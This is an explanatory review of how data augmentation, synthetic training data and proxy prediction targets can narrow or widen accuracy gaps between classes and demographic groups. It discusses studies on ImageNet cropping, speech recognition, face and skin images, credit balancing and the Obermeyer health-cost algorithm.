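If cropping had no effect on any class, a simple test at 99% confidence would still flag about 1% of classes by chance. The share flagged for ResNet-50 is well above 1%, but the shares for the other two models are not, so the test gives much stronger evidence of harm from cropping for ResNet-50. The test also misses classes that gain less than others, so cropping can widen the gap between two classes undetected if accuracy falls on neither.

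The weight decay results are harder to explain, because weight decay doesn't alter pictures and so cannot make a label wrong. Yet many more classes failed to benefit from it than from cropping. Balestriero and colleagues suggest that classes differ in how complex a model they need, and that the setting with the best average suits most classes but harms a few. This explanation doesn't fit the ConvNeXt-Tiny results very well, since weight decay failed to help most of that model's classes.

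Theory gives some support to the idea that regularisation can both help and harm. *The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation* (Lin, Kaushik and colleagues, 2022) shows that augmentation has two effects in linear models. It makes the model less likely to fit noise, which helps, and it changes the relative strength of different patterns in the data, which can help or harm. However, the paper analyses overall error, not error by class.

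The effects of cropping can also carry over to a new task. Balestriero and colleagues took ResNet-50 models pretrained on ImageNet, froze their weights and trained a new final layer on iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs with 10,000 classes. Accuracy on one class fell from 70% to 30% when pretraining included random cropping. This is an extreme case, but a developer who downloads a pretrained model may be unable to tell which classes its augmentation has hurt.

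### Corrected labels and overlapping classes

ImageNet gives each photograph a single label, even when the photograph shows several objects or fits two labels that mean the same thing. For instance, "sunglass" and "sunglasses" are separate classes. A model that starts to predict "sunglasses" more often loses accuracy on "sunglass" without getting worse at recognising objects.

*Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024) repeated the cropping experiment and scored it again with corrected labels, which accept any reasonable answer. The 50 classes that lost the most accuracy under the original labels lost about 5% on average with those labels, but only 1% with the corrected ones. The correction also reduced the number of classes that lost more than 4% from 83 to 37, and none lost more than 11%. Accuracy on "barn spider",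 the most quoted example of harm, was highest under the strongest cropping once the labels were corrected, so the apparent harm to that class seems to have been mostly a labelling problem.

Some of the harm was real. Kirichenko and colleagues sorted the confusions in the most affected classes into four types. They left out animals because their labels are especially unreliable.

| Type of confusion | Approximate share | Example |
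|---|---|---|
| Similar kinds of object | 53% | Frying pan and wok |
| Objects that often appear together | 21% | Academic gown and mortarboard |
| Labels with nearly the same meaning | 16% | Sunglass and sunglasses |
| Unrelated objects | 10% | Bath towel and pillow |

In most of these cases, cropping makes two classes look more alike. A crop from a photograph of a car may show little more than a wheel, but the model is still trained to label it "car". Suppose a dataset has 1,000 photographs of cars and 1,000 of wheels, and 200 of the wheel photographs show a wheel attached to a car. In each pass through the data, strong cropping reduces 300 of the car photographs to a wheel and a bit of bodywork. The model then sees 500 such pictures, 300 labelled "car" and 200 labelled "wheel", so it learns to label them all "car". It mislabels the 200 wheel photographs, and accuracy on wheels falls to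 80%.

This would explain why an earlier remedy failed. Balestriero and colleagues tried cropping only the classes that benefited from it, but the uncropped classes lost accuracy just as quickly as before. They suspected that cropping nearly all the data regularises the whole model. Kirichenko and colleagues point instead to the overlap between classes. Leaving the wheels uncropped does not remove the 300 car crops that look like wheels. If milder cropping of cars reduced that number to 100, the 200 wheel photographs would outnumber those crops and the model would predict "wheel".

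Kirichenko and colleagues looked for classes like "car" that the model predicted by mistake more often as cropping got stronger. For each one, they chose the cropping strength that minimised the total of two errors: labelling other images as that class and failing to recognise images that belong to it.

| Cropping | Accuracy on the 50 most affected classes | Accuracy on the other 950 | Average accuracy |
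|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (8% limit) | 53.93% | 77.99% | 76.79% |
| Milder for all classes (60% limit) | 59.11% | 75.47% | 74.65% |
| None for the classes it hurts | 43.02% | 77.85% | 76.11% |
| Adjusted for 50 classes named by mistake | 56.34% | 77.75% | 76.68% |

Kirichenko and colleagues' remedy raised accuracy on the affected classes by about 2.4 points (they report 2.5%) and lowered average accuracy by only 0.1 points. Using milder cropping for every class raised accuracy on the affected classes by more than twice as much but lowered the average by over two points. In a vision transformer, adjusting the augmentation for just ten classes raised accuracy on the affected ones from 52.28% to 55.49%. The researchers appear to have chosen the adjustments using the same images they used to score the results, so the gain on new photographs could be smaller.

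Overlap is also likely to favour larger classes, because the model does best by predicting whichever label is more common among similar pictures. In ImageNet, 104 of the 1,000 classes have fewer training photographs than the rest. Of these, 21% were among the most affected classes, compared with at most 10% of all classes.

### Mixing two images

Some augmentations combine two examples and their labels. Mixup blends two pictures, so a mixture of 70% dolphin and 30% lamp gets the label "0.7 dolphin, 0.3 lamp". CutMix pastes a rectangle from one picture into another, and PuzzleMix is designed to keep the most informative parts of both. The mixed label is meant to reflect what the new picture contains, but the dolphin may be unrecognisable behind the lamp even if it makes up 70% of the blend.

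*The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation Are Class Dependent* (Lee, Lee and Kim, 2023) tested these methods on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures in 100 classes, and on ImageNet. In one network trained on CIFAR-100, Mixup raised average accuracy but lowered it for 24 classes. "Beetle" gained 7.33 points and "dolphin" lost 6.67. In the same network, CutMix lowered accuracy for only 13 classes and PuzzleMix for 6, perhaps because both keep parts of each picture intact.

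On ImageNet, Mixup raised average accuracy from 76.89% to 77.75%, but accuracy fell in 332 classes. CutMix raised the average to 78.52%, and accuracy fell in 225 classes. These counts include any drop, however small, and the average drop was only about two points, or one photograph in 50. Many of the 332 classes may therefore have lost accuracy by chance.

As Lee and colleagues mixed pictures more strongly, a trained classifier usually stopped recognising the classes that Mixup had hurt before those it had helped. Their remedy, DropMix, leaves a random share of the training pictures unmixed. On ImageNet, leaving 10% unmixed reduced the number of classes that lost accuracy from 332 to 316 for Mixup and from 225 to 187 for CutMix, and slightly raised average accuracy. In one small network on CIFAR-100, leaving 40% unmixed reduced the number from 32 to 21. Lee and colleagues tested only images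 and left text to future work.

### Tests on groups of people

Object classes differ from groups of people because the model has to predict a class such as "wheel", whereas a person's accent or skin tone usually should not affect the prediction. Augmentation could still disadvantage a group by erasing details that matter more for its members, or by imitating the variation within one group but not another. There are far fewer direct tests of this than of harm to object classes, and most are small.

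The clearest evidence comes from speech recognition. Patel, Hutiri and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition*, trained a system on about 430 hours of Dutch from adult native speakers. They trained it again with extra copies of the recordings at 90% and 110% of normal speed, and a third time with these copies and masking, which hides random stretches of time and bands of frequency. The table gives the word error rate (mistakes per word spoken) for people reading aloud.

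| Speakers | No augmentation | Speed changes | Speed changes and masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native adults | 9.5% | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| Native children | 41.6% | 35.1% | 35.0% |
| Native teenagers | 21.5% | 19.9% | 18.4% |
| Native adults over 65 | 27.7% | 26.7% | 25.7% |
| Non-native teenagers | 52.2% | 52.8% | 49.6% |
| Non-native adults | 57.2% | 58.5% | 57.5% |

Changing the speed narrowed the gap between native children and native adults from 32.1 to 28.2 points, but it widened the gap between non-native and native adults by 3.9 points, from 47.7 to 51.6. Masking brought that gap down only to 50.6. The recordings of native adults come from a different collection, which may account for part of the gaps themselves, but all three systems were tested on the same recordings.

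*Using Data Augmentations and VTLN to Reduce Bias* (Patel and Scharenborg, 2023) reports much the same pattern in an earlier version of this experiment and offers an explanation. Speeding up a recording raises its frequencies, which makes an adult sound more like a child, but it doesn't produce a non-native speaker's pronunciations. The extra copies also tripled the amount of native speech, which made the training data even less like non-native speech. The two experiments share a laboratory and most of their data, so their agreement is only weak confirmation of the pattern.

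The result also depends on the kind of speech and the comparison group. When people were talking to a machine, speed changes and masking together reduced non-native adults' error rate from 59.4% to 54.4%. Their gap with native adults in telephone conversations narrowed slightly, from 35.7 to 34.5 points. But native teenagers improved much more, so their gap with non-native adults grew from 20.8 to 28.0 points.

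*The Impact of Balancing Real and Synthetic Data on Accuracy and Fairness* (Atzori, Cosseddu and colleagues, 2024) compares face recognition models trained with and without RandAugment, which applies a random selection of changes to colour and geometry. The models decided whether two photographs showed the same person. With one mixture of real and computer-generated training faces, RandAugment raised average accuracy from 76.60% to 76.72%. Accuracy rose for the groups labelled Asian, Caucasian and Indian, but fell from 73.08% to 71.35% for the group labelled African.

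Atzori and colleagues report both versions for ten training sets. The gap between Caucasian and African faces widened in eight of them and narrowed in two. Five of the increases were larger than two points and the other three were below 0.3. The training sets share many of the same faces, so they aren't ten independent tests. Atzori and colleagues also didn't test the colour and geometric changes separately, so the cause is unclear.

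Changing the colours of training images has an obvious use in dermatology because most public collections of skin images show mainly light skin. *Improving Skin Color Diversity in Cancer Detection* tested classifiers on images with a different mix of skin colours from the training set. The AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.63 without augmentation, 0.66 with flips, rotations and noise, and 0.72 with computer-generated changes in skin colour. In *Automated Disentangling Analysis of Skin Colour for Lesion Images* (2026), colour augmentation also improved average accuracy over ten repetitions. These overall scores don't show whether the classifiers improved for people with dark skin.

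*CAMEO* (Attia and Mukherjee, 2026) tried to train a melanoma classifier to ignore the skin around a lesion. The program estimates which part of the image is the lesion and repaints only the surroundings in one of six skin tones. Errors caused by changes in the background fell nearly fourfold, and accuracy held steady. Random backgrounds also helped, which suggests that the benefit came from varying the surroundings and not from the particular tones.

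Repainting preserves the label only if the program finds the lesion correctly. On average, the overlap between its estimates and outlines drawn by dermatologists was 42% of their combined area, so it must sometimes have painted over part of a lesion or kept some of the original skin. The method also leaves the lesion's colour unchanged, which could be a problem for conditions that involve redness, because redness often looks purple, brown or grey on dark skin.

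Attia and Mukherjee's test set had only 100 real images of dark skin, 50 of them melanomas, so missing two more melanomas would lower the true positive rate by four percentage points. The review *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision* recommends reporting error rates for every skin type where the data allow it. Without larger test sets, those rates will be too uncertain to show whether an augmentation has narrowed or widened the gap between skin types.

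## When do synthetic examples narrow a gap between groups, and when do they widen it?

Developers can crop a photograph or speed up a recording to make another version of a real example. They also add synthetic examples, such as invented loan applicants, computer-generated scans or sentences with "he" changed to "she", often to help a group with few examples in the data. These additions can narrow the gap between groups, but they can widen it if they mostly benefit the other group or misrepresent the people they stand for.

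### Copying and inventing records

The simplest way to get more examples of a small group is to copy the existing ones, which is called oversampling. Suppose a bank has records of only 30 reliable borrowers in group B. Adding 49 copies of each gives it 1,500 records and makes errors on those 30 people count for more in training, but it adds no information about other reliable borrowers in B. *Affinity and Diversity* (Gontijo-Lopes, Cubuk and colleagues, 2020) found that altering images improved a classifier's accuracy only when it increased the number of distinct training examples. Copying can still change which applicants a model approves, because it changes the proportions in the data.

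SMOTE, a common alternative, picks a real record and one of the most similar records of the same kind, then creates a new record at a random point between them. If one reliable borrower earns $30,000 and owes $2,000, and another earns $40,000 and owes $6,000, SMOTE might add a borrower who earns $35,000 and owes $4,000. Developers can also train a generative model, which learns the overall pattern of the real records and draws new ones from it.

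### Unequal base rates

Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, work out when adding synthetic examples reduces the equal opportunity gap. They divide the data into four cells by group (A or B) and by whether the person should get a positive decision. Their model doesn't use group membership and approves anyone whose estimated probability is at least 50%.

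Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 past borrowers, of whom 500 in A and 200 in B repaid, so the base rates are 0.5 and 0.2. The odds of repayment (the probability of repaying divided by the probability of defaulting) are 1 in A and 0.25 in B, so the odds ratio (OR) is 4. To equalise the base rates, the bank adds 600 synthetic borrowers who repaid to group B, which then has 800 who repaid and 800 who did not. The bank has added three synthetic borrowers for each real borrower in B who repaid, which equals OR − 1.

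These additions raise the model's estimates most for applicants who resemble B's reliable borrowers. The formula uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds:

Increase in log-odds at x = log(1 + (OR − 1) × w)

Here *x* is a set of features, such as income and debt, and *w* is group B's share of the reliable borrowers with features close to *x*. Suppose the bank has 70 real borrowers with features close to *x*, and 20 of them repaid, ten from each group. The model gives similar applicants a 29% chance of repaying, so the bank rejects them. The bank then adds three synthetic borrowers, also marked as repaid, for each of B's ten. Now 50 out of 100 have repaid, the estimate rises to 50%, and the bank approves these applicants. The formula gives the same answer. It adds log(1 + 3 × 0.5), or about 0.92, to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by 2.5, from 20:50 to 50:50.

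| B's share of nearby reliable borrowers (*w*) | Increase in log-odds | Lowest original estimate that now leads to approval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.47 | 38% |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 29% |
| 1 | 1.39 | 20% |

Since the model ignores group membership, applicants from A with the same features benefit too. Say that before balancing, the bank approved 400 of A's 500 reliable borrowers (80%) and 120 of B's 200 (60%), a gap of 20 percentage points. If balancing leads the bank to approve 40 more reliable borrowers from each group, the rates become 88% and 80%, and the gap narrows to 8 points. If the bank instead approves 80 more from A and 20 more from B, the rates become 96% and 70%, and the gap widens to 26 points.

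Ma and colleagues' proof therefore assumes that B's share of the reliable borrowers just below the cut-off is larger than its share of all reliable borrowers, which is 29% here (200 out of 700). It also assumes that enough reliable borrowers are just below the cut-off to make a difference, and that balancing does not overshoot and leave A with the lower true positive rate. These conditions may not hold, but a bank can check them using real applicants it left out of training.

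Narrowing the gap this way can increase defaults. If the original 29% estimate was accurate, the model now overstates the chance of repayment for applicants with those features, and 71% of those newly approved will default. But if B's low base rate comes from how the bank collected its records, and the groups actually repay equally often, the balanced data would be closer to the truth.

### Unequal group sizes

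A gap can also appear when the groups have the same base rate but one is much larger. Suppose that among applicants with a certain income and debt, 40% in A and 60% in B repay, perhaps because most people in B live where housing is cheaper. If nine in ten of these applicants belong to A, the combined rate is 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 60%, or 42%, and the model rejects them all. With equal numbers from each group, the rate would be 50% and the model would approve them. Collecting more data in the same proportions wouldn't help, because 42% is the correct combined rate.

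Ma and colleagues show that increasing B's share of the data raises the model's estimate of repayment only where members of B are more likely to repay than members of A with the same features. Where they are less likely to repay, the estimate falls. This second case will tend to be more common in a group with a lower base rate of repayment. If a developer enlarges such a group without changing its mix of outcomes, the model could reject more of the members who would repay.

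### Why exact balance may not be best

Full balancing deals with both problems by enlarging every combination of group and label to the size of the largest. One of Ma and colleagues' simulations starts with 2,000 positive and 3,000 negative examples in group A, and 1,000 positive and 3,000 negative examples in group B. Full balancing adds 1,000 positive examples to A and 2,000 to B, bringing the total to 12,000.

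Their guarantee for full balancing subtracts a penalty for the generator's mistakes:

Reduction in gap ≥ gain with a perfect generator − C × √ε

*C* is larger when more people are near the decision boundary, where small changes can alter the outcome. *ε* measures how far each cell's synthetic examples differ from real ones, weighted by the synthetic examples' share of the final dataset. In the simulation, B's synthetic positives make up 2,000 of the 12,000 examples, so one-sixth of their error counts towards *ε*. The penalty is proportional to the square root of *ε*, so a developer has to cut *ε* to a quarter of its value to halve the penalty. The smallest cell is the most likely to cause problems, because it needs the most synthetic examples and has the fewest real ones to base them on.

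Even with a perfect generator, full balancing may leave a gap because it equalises the number of examples in each cell but not their features. If B's reliable borrowers have shorter credit histories than A's, more of them may still fall below the cut-off.

Ma and colleagues therefore propose searching for better numbers of synthetic examples. Their program changes the number in one cell at a time, retrains the model and measures the gap on real data held out from training. It rejects changes that reduce accuracy too much. The table shows the simulation's results, averaged over 200 runs.

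| Training data | Equal opportunity gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.280 | 61.9% |
| Balanced by giving real examples different weights | 0.236 | 73.5% |
| Balanced with SMOTE | 0.214 | 75.6% |
| SMOTE, with amounts chosen by the search | 0.145 | 75.3% |

All four cells were the same size in the test data, which favors models trained on balanced data. On a population with the original proportions, accuracy could improve less or even fall. The simulation also doesn't directly test the guarantee, which requires the generator's error to be small. SMOTE may not meet that requirement because it places every new record on a line between two real ones.

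In another simulation, Ma and colleagues reduced the number of positive examples in group B from 1,500 to 30. Balancing usually kept the gap much smaller than it was without balancing, but its results became unstable when B had very few positive examples. At that point, the gap without balancing also shrank, because the model missed more positive cases in both groups.

They also tested COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, predicting who would reoffend within two years. Full balancing reduced the gap between men and women, and the search reduced it further. But after they adjusted the thresholds for each sex to limit the gap, full balancing sometimes gave worse predictions than the original data. A smaller gap means that the model identifies future reoffenders of both sexes at more similar rates. This does not obviously benefit either sex, because a prediction of reoffending is bad for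 the defendant.

### Synthetic chest scans

Real medical images are often scarcest for the patients a model serves worst. Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, tried to fill these gaps with synthetic chest scans. They adapted Stable Diffusion 2.1, a model that generates images from text, to produce scans from prompts giving a patient's age, sex and COVID-19 status. They generated 40,000 scan slices (cross-sectional images), 2,000 for each of 20 combinations of age group, sex and diagnosis.

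They scored the resulting classifiers with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guesses. The table shows the average score across ten groups defined by age and sex, and the lowest group score.

| Training data | Average score | Worst-group score |
|---|---|---|
| 58,499 real slices | 0.784 | 0.172 |
| 58,499 real and 40,000 synthetic | 0.852 | 0.33 |
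| 40,000 real and 40,000 synthetic | 0.852 | 0.31 |
| 500 real and 40,000 synthetic | 0.696 | 0.157 |
| 40,000 synthetic first, then 585 real | 0.805 | 0.524 |

Adding the synthetic slices improved both scores when there was plenty of real data. The average score exceeded that of the model trained on all the real data once the mixture included about 20,000 real slices. Ibrahim and colleagues say that adding synthetic slices to only 500 real ones harmed performance, but they compare the result with models trained on far more real data. They report no model trained on the 500 real slices alone, so the synthetic slices might still have helped.

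Training order made a large difference. When Ibrahim and colleagues mixed 500 real slices with the synthetic ones, the synthetic slices outnumbered them 80 to 1, so the classifier probably learned the generator's quirks. Training on the synthetic slices first and then adjusting the model gently on 585 real ones more than tripled the worst-group score. The demographic balance of the synthetic slices also seems to have mattered. When it matched that of the real data, the average score after both stages stayed below 0.784, however many real slices the second stage used.

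Ibrahim and colleagues overstate the two-stage result when they describe it as a hundredfold reduction in real data, because the generator was trained on 62,829 real slices from 644 other patients. Their description of the data also suggests that they tested the classifiers on scans from those same 644 patients. If so, the synthetic slices could have contained information about the test set, and the gains on new patients could be smaller.

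It is also unclear how well the generator represented each group. A separate classifier recognised the requested sex in about 85% of the synthetic slices but the requested age group in only 33–37%, where guessing would give 20%. Classifier error could explain part of the low age figure, since age may be hard to judge from a chest scan. Still, equal numbers of prompts for each age group may not produce a set balanced by age.

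The same images can help measure gaps when a group has few test patients. For groups with fewer than 1,500 real test slices, scores on a large synthetic test set were off by 0.081 on average, compared with 0.183 for scores on the small real test set. For larger groups, the real slices were more accurate, with an average error of 0.070 compared with 0.178 for the synthetic set. These comparisons may involve the same overlap with the generator's training data.

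### How generators fail small groups

A generator trained on only a few real records may reproduce them almost exactly. The dataset then has more records, but the new ones add no more information than copies would. Ma and colleagues point out that synthetic examples based on the same records are not independent evidence about the population. A generator that has also learned from other data can add new information, but it may bring in that data's biases.

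A generator can also produce examples that are less varied than the real data. Suppose half of B's reliable borrowers are salaried and half are self-employed, but nearly all the synthetic ones are salaried. Adding them would lead the bank to approve more salaried applicants in B, which would raise the group's overall true positive rate but help self-employed applicants little.

Finally, a generator may fill in missing details with stereotypes. The filtered version of DALL·E 2 drew chief executives almost exclusively as men, so its pictures would be poor training data for a system that recognises people's jobs.

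Synthetic patient records show how much a generator can change the make-up of a dataset. Salarian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MedEqualizer*, trained three generative adversarial networks on the MIMIC-III hospital records. In this type of generator, one network produces records and another is trained to tell them from real ones. The study then compared the share of each patient subgroup, such as older Asian women, in the real and synthetic data. It counted a subgroup as highly under-represented if its synthetic share was less than 80% of its real share, and highly over-represented if it was more than 125%.

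To reduce these distortions, they generated extra records for each combination of age, race and sex that had fewer than 150 real records, bringing each one up to 150. They then retrained the generators on the real and generated records together. The table gives the number of subgroups in each category before and after this change.

| Generator | Highly under-represented | Highly over-represented | Within about 10% of real share |
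|---|---|---|---|
| MedGAN | 25 → 12 | 17 → 14 | 31 → 44 |
| HealthGAN | 24 → 13 | 26 → 15 | 25 → 47 |
| CTGAN | 21 → 16 | 32 → 26 | 22 → 31 |

The paper also gives HealthGAN's last figure as 38, but the direction is the same for all three generators. Many subgroups still made up the wrong share of the data afterwards, and the right share doesn't guarantee realistic patients. MedGAN and HealthGAN cannot generate records for a chosen subgroup, so Salarian and colleagues trained a separate generator for each small subgroup, each on fewer than 150 people. They kept only batches of records that fell within the range of the real data and that a simple classifier struggled to distinguish from real patients. A generator that copied its training records could pass both checks. Salarian and colleagues did not train a medical model on the synthetic records, so the experiment doesn't show whether adding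 them would narrow a gap in diagnosis or treatment.

### Training repeatedly on generated text

As more generated text appears online, developers may train new models on the output of old ones. Repeating this can cause model collapse, in which each generation loses some of the rarer patterns in the original data. For example, a text generator might write about male nurses less often than they appear in the original data, and a model trained on its output might write about them even less often.

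In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tested whether this process also increases bias. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions, then used it to generate new biographies for five further rounds of training. In the "seeded" version, the model completed real biographies from their first 30 tokens (words or parts of words). In the "few-shot" version, it wrote new ones after seeing three real examples. Each round either continued from the previous round's model or started afresh.

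After each round, the model had to choose a real person's profession from two options. The gap score is based on the squared differences between men's and women's true positive rates in each profession. It started at 13.18 after training on the human biographies. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam used to measure general ability, started at 42.1%.

| Method | Gap after one round | Gap after five rounds | MMLU after five rounds |
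|---|---|---|---|
| Continued, seeded | 15.84 | 19.38 | 32.1% |
| Continued, few-shot | 16.36 | 13.45 | 24.6% |
| Fresh start, seeded | 17.51 | 17.92 | 39.1% |
| Fresh start, few-shot | 16.39 | 18.90 | 37.3% |

The gap grew in the first round under all four methods, and in three of them it was still well above its starting level after five rounds. In the continued, seeded version, the model became relatively better at recognising female nurses and male professors, which suggests that it was strengthening existing associations. In the continued, few-shot version, the gap peaked at 18.82 and then fell, but this was hardly an improvement, because the model's accuracy in identifying professions dropped from 80% to 72% and its MMLU score ended at about the level of guessing.

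The size of the increase is uncertain because the score sometimes moved by more than four points between consecutive rounds. The share of CrowS-Pairs sentences on which the model preferred the stereotype also showed no steady trend. In the continued, seeded version, it rose from 57.8% to 61.3% after one round and was 55.6% after five.

Proskurina and colleagues argue that bias grows before the usual signs of collapse appear. The first round supports this, since the gap in the continued, seeded version grew by 2.66 while its MMLU score fell by less than 0.2 points. By the third round, though, the score had fallen by more than six points. They also cite as evidence that the model got better at predicting its training text, but its predecessor generated that text, which may have become more predictable.

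These rounds used only generated biographies, some with human-written openings, whereas most developers would mix generated text with human text. Proskurina and colleagues cite earlier work showing that enough human data can prevent or reduce model collapse. Their experiment doesn't show how much human data would prevent the growth in bias, or whether larger models would behave the same way.

### Swapping the group in a sentence

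Counterfactual data augmentation adds text in a more targeted way. A program finds words that indicate a group and replaces them with their counterparts for another, so "He is a software developer" becomes "She is a software developer". If a dataset has 90 sentences that call an engineer "he" and 10 that call one "she", adding a swapped copy of each gives 100 of each kind, and the pronoun no longer predicts the profession. Other clues to gender, such as first names or hobbies, can remain.

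*LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems* (2025) reports that adding examples with swapped pronouns reduced a text classifier's accuracy gap between male and female examples from 7.2 percentage points to 0.7, with a small loss of overall accuracy. Having a language model rewrite whole sentences can produce more natural and varied examples, but in this test it reduced the gap only to 1.9 points.

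Swapping gendered words can easily produce nonsense. "Her" can correspond to either "his" or "him", so a program has to work out which one fits. If it changes the pronouns but not the names, it may write "John finished her speech". A swap can also produce a sentence that is grammatical but false. "Henry VIII had six wives" becomes "Henry VIII had six husbands", and a note about a man's prostate cancer becomes one about a woman's.

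Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) built a more careful version in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*. Their program skips sentences with signs of political or historical content, such as certain keywords and years. In the remaining sentences, a language model usually picks a replacement that fits the context, and a language model then checks the finished sentence for grammatical and factual errors.

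Choosing which words to swap is also difficult. When Görge and colleagues reviewed a widely used list of 222 male and female word pairs, they kept only 171. Religion and age are harder than gender because many words have no equivalent in another group. For instance, "Hafiz" means someone who has memorised the Quran, and "parent" could describe an adult of almost any age.

Görge and colleagues removed strong stereotypes from text, swapped the groups mentioned in it, and fine-tuned several language models of 0.6 billion to 8 billion weights on the result. The models did not consistently do better on bias benchmarks. The benchmarks may partly explain this, but a modest amount of edited text may also be too little to undo associations from pretraining. Görge and colleagues add that many studies compare the fine-tuned model only with the original, which doesn't separate the effect of swapping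 from the effect of fine-tuning itself.

Speech researchers apply the same idea when they change the pitch and resonance of a recording so that a man sounds like a woman. Accents are harder to swap. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of bias in speech systems, describes an attempt to help non-native speakers of Dutch by converting their recordings to new voices. The conversion kept the accent, so it added speakers to the group without creating a counterfactual. In another experiment in the survey, synthetic accents improved recognition only for the accents used in training, and one model pretrained on native speech made more errors on some accents.

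## What happens when a model is trained to predict a poor stand-in for the real goal?

Better training data helps little if the model learns to predict the wrong quantity, as in Suresh and Guttag's example of a hiring model that learned to predict assessors' ratings. If a proxy tracks the goal differently in two groups, a model can predict the proxy perfectly and still treat the groups unequally.

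### From a goal to a target

*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) divides building a predictive model into two steps. Developers first choose a recorded quantity to stand for the goal (measurement), then train a model to estimate that quantity from the information available at the time of the decision (prediction). They can check the prediction step against records held out from training, but not the measurement step, because the records don't contain the goal itself. Many developers take the measurement step without noticing. For example, a team that trains a model on rearrests and calls its output a risk of reoffending has assumed that rearrest and reoffending are the same.

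Suppose a hospital wants to give extra nursing support to its sickest patients. Groups A and B have equal needs, but the hospital has no direct measure of need. It spends $1,000 a year per unit of need on patients in A and only $700 on patients in B, perhaps because people in B find it harder to get appointments. The hospital trains a model that predicts spending perfectly, and enrols everyone whose predicted spending is at least $8,000.

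Need at which a patient enters = 8,000 / spending per unit of need

The hospital enrols patients in A once their need reaches 8 (8,000/1,000) and patients in B once it reaches about 11.4 (8,000/700), so patients in B have to be 43% sicker to get the same help. If each group has 1,000 people whose needs are spread evenly from 0 to 16, the hospital enrols 500 people from A and 286 from B. Among people with a need of at least 8, it enrols everyone in A and 57% of those in B, which is an equal opportunity gap of 0.43.

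An auditor who compared predicted with actual spending would find no error in either group, just as an auditor who trusted the assessors' ratings could find none in the hiring model.

The gap arises because the hospital spends different amounts on the two groups for the same need. If it spent $700 per unit of need on everybody, both groups would enter at a need of 11.4, and lowering the cut-off to $5,600 would admit everyone with a need of at least 8. A separate cut-off of $5,600 for group B would also close the gap in the original example. But to choose that number, the hospital would have to measure need in both groups, and it could then train the model on need instead.

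### The health-cost algorithm

Many American health systems run care management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to choose candidates. By industry estimates, they apply such tools to about 200 million people a year.

The 2019 paper *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, examined one of the most widely used of these tools, using the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm predicted a patient's total medical costs in the next year from one year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs. It did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of scores for its programme and asked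 doctors to consider those above the 55th.

At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Laboratory results and vital signs showed the same pattern. At equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Based on earlier studies of diabetes, the difference in long-term blood sugar implied a 30% difference in the risk of death.

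The algorithm nevertheless predicted costs well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Their costs were lower for surgery and specialists but higher for emergency visits and dialysis. All the patients had insurance, so lack of cover cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes it harder to get to appointments, and that distrust and discrimination also reduce the care that Black patients receive. Leaving race out of the inputs did not help, because past claims already reflect the lower spending.

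To estimate how many patients this affected, the researchers simulated a programme without the disparity. They replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The Black share of patients automatically identified for extra help rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

This widely quoted figure probably overstates what a better algorithm could achieve. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which no algorithm can predict perfectly. It also moved only Black patients in and only White patients out, so sicker White patients below the cut-off never got a place.

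A second experiment gives a better estimate of how much bias the choice of target introduced. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way, on the same patients, changing only the target. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores from each model. "Avoidable costs" are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
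|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients in the selected group. The new group accounted for a smaller share of total costs, as expected, but almost the same share of avoidable costs.

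Doctors made the final enrolment decisions but corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among people with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health would have made it 29.2%.

The study covers one hospital, but the algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million commercially insured patients nationwide. It calculated that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. When the study was published, they were working together to include such changes in a later version of the algorithm.

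Chronic conditions are also an imperfect target. A condition counts only if a doctor has recorded it, so if Black patients' illnesses more often go undiagnosed, the study understates the disparity. The approach assumes that the sickest patients benefit most from the programme, but some may be too ill for extra appointments to make much difference.

Later researchers have returned to this case several times. Obermeyer and colleagues could not publish the patients' records, so they released synthetic data that imitates them. Researchers can use this data to test new methods, but not as independent evidence about other hospitals.

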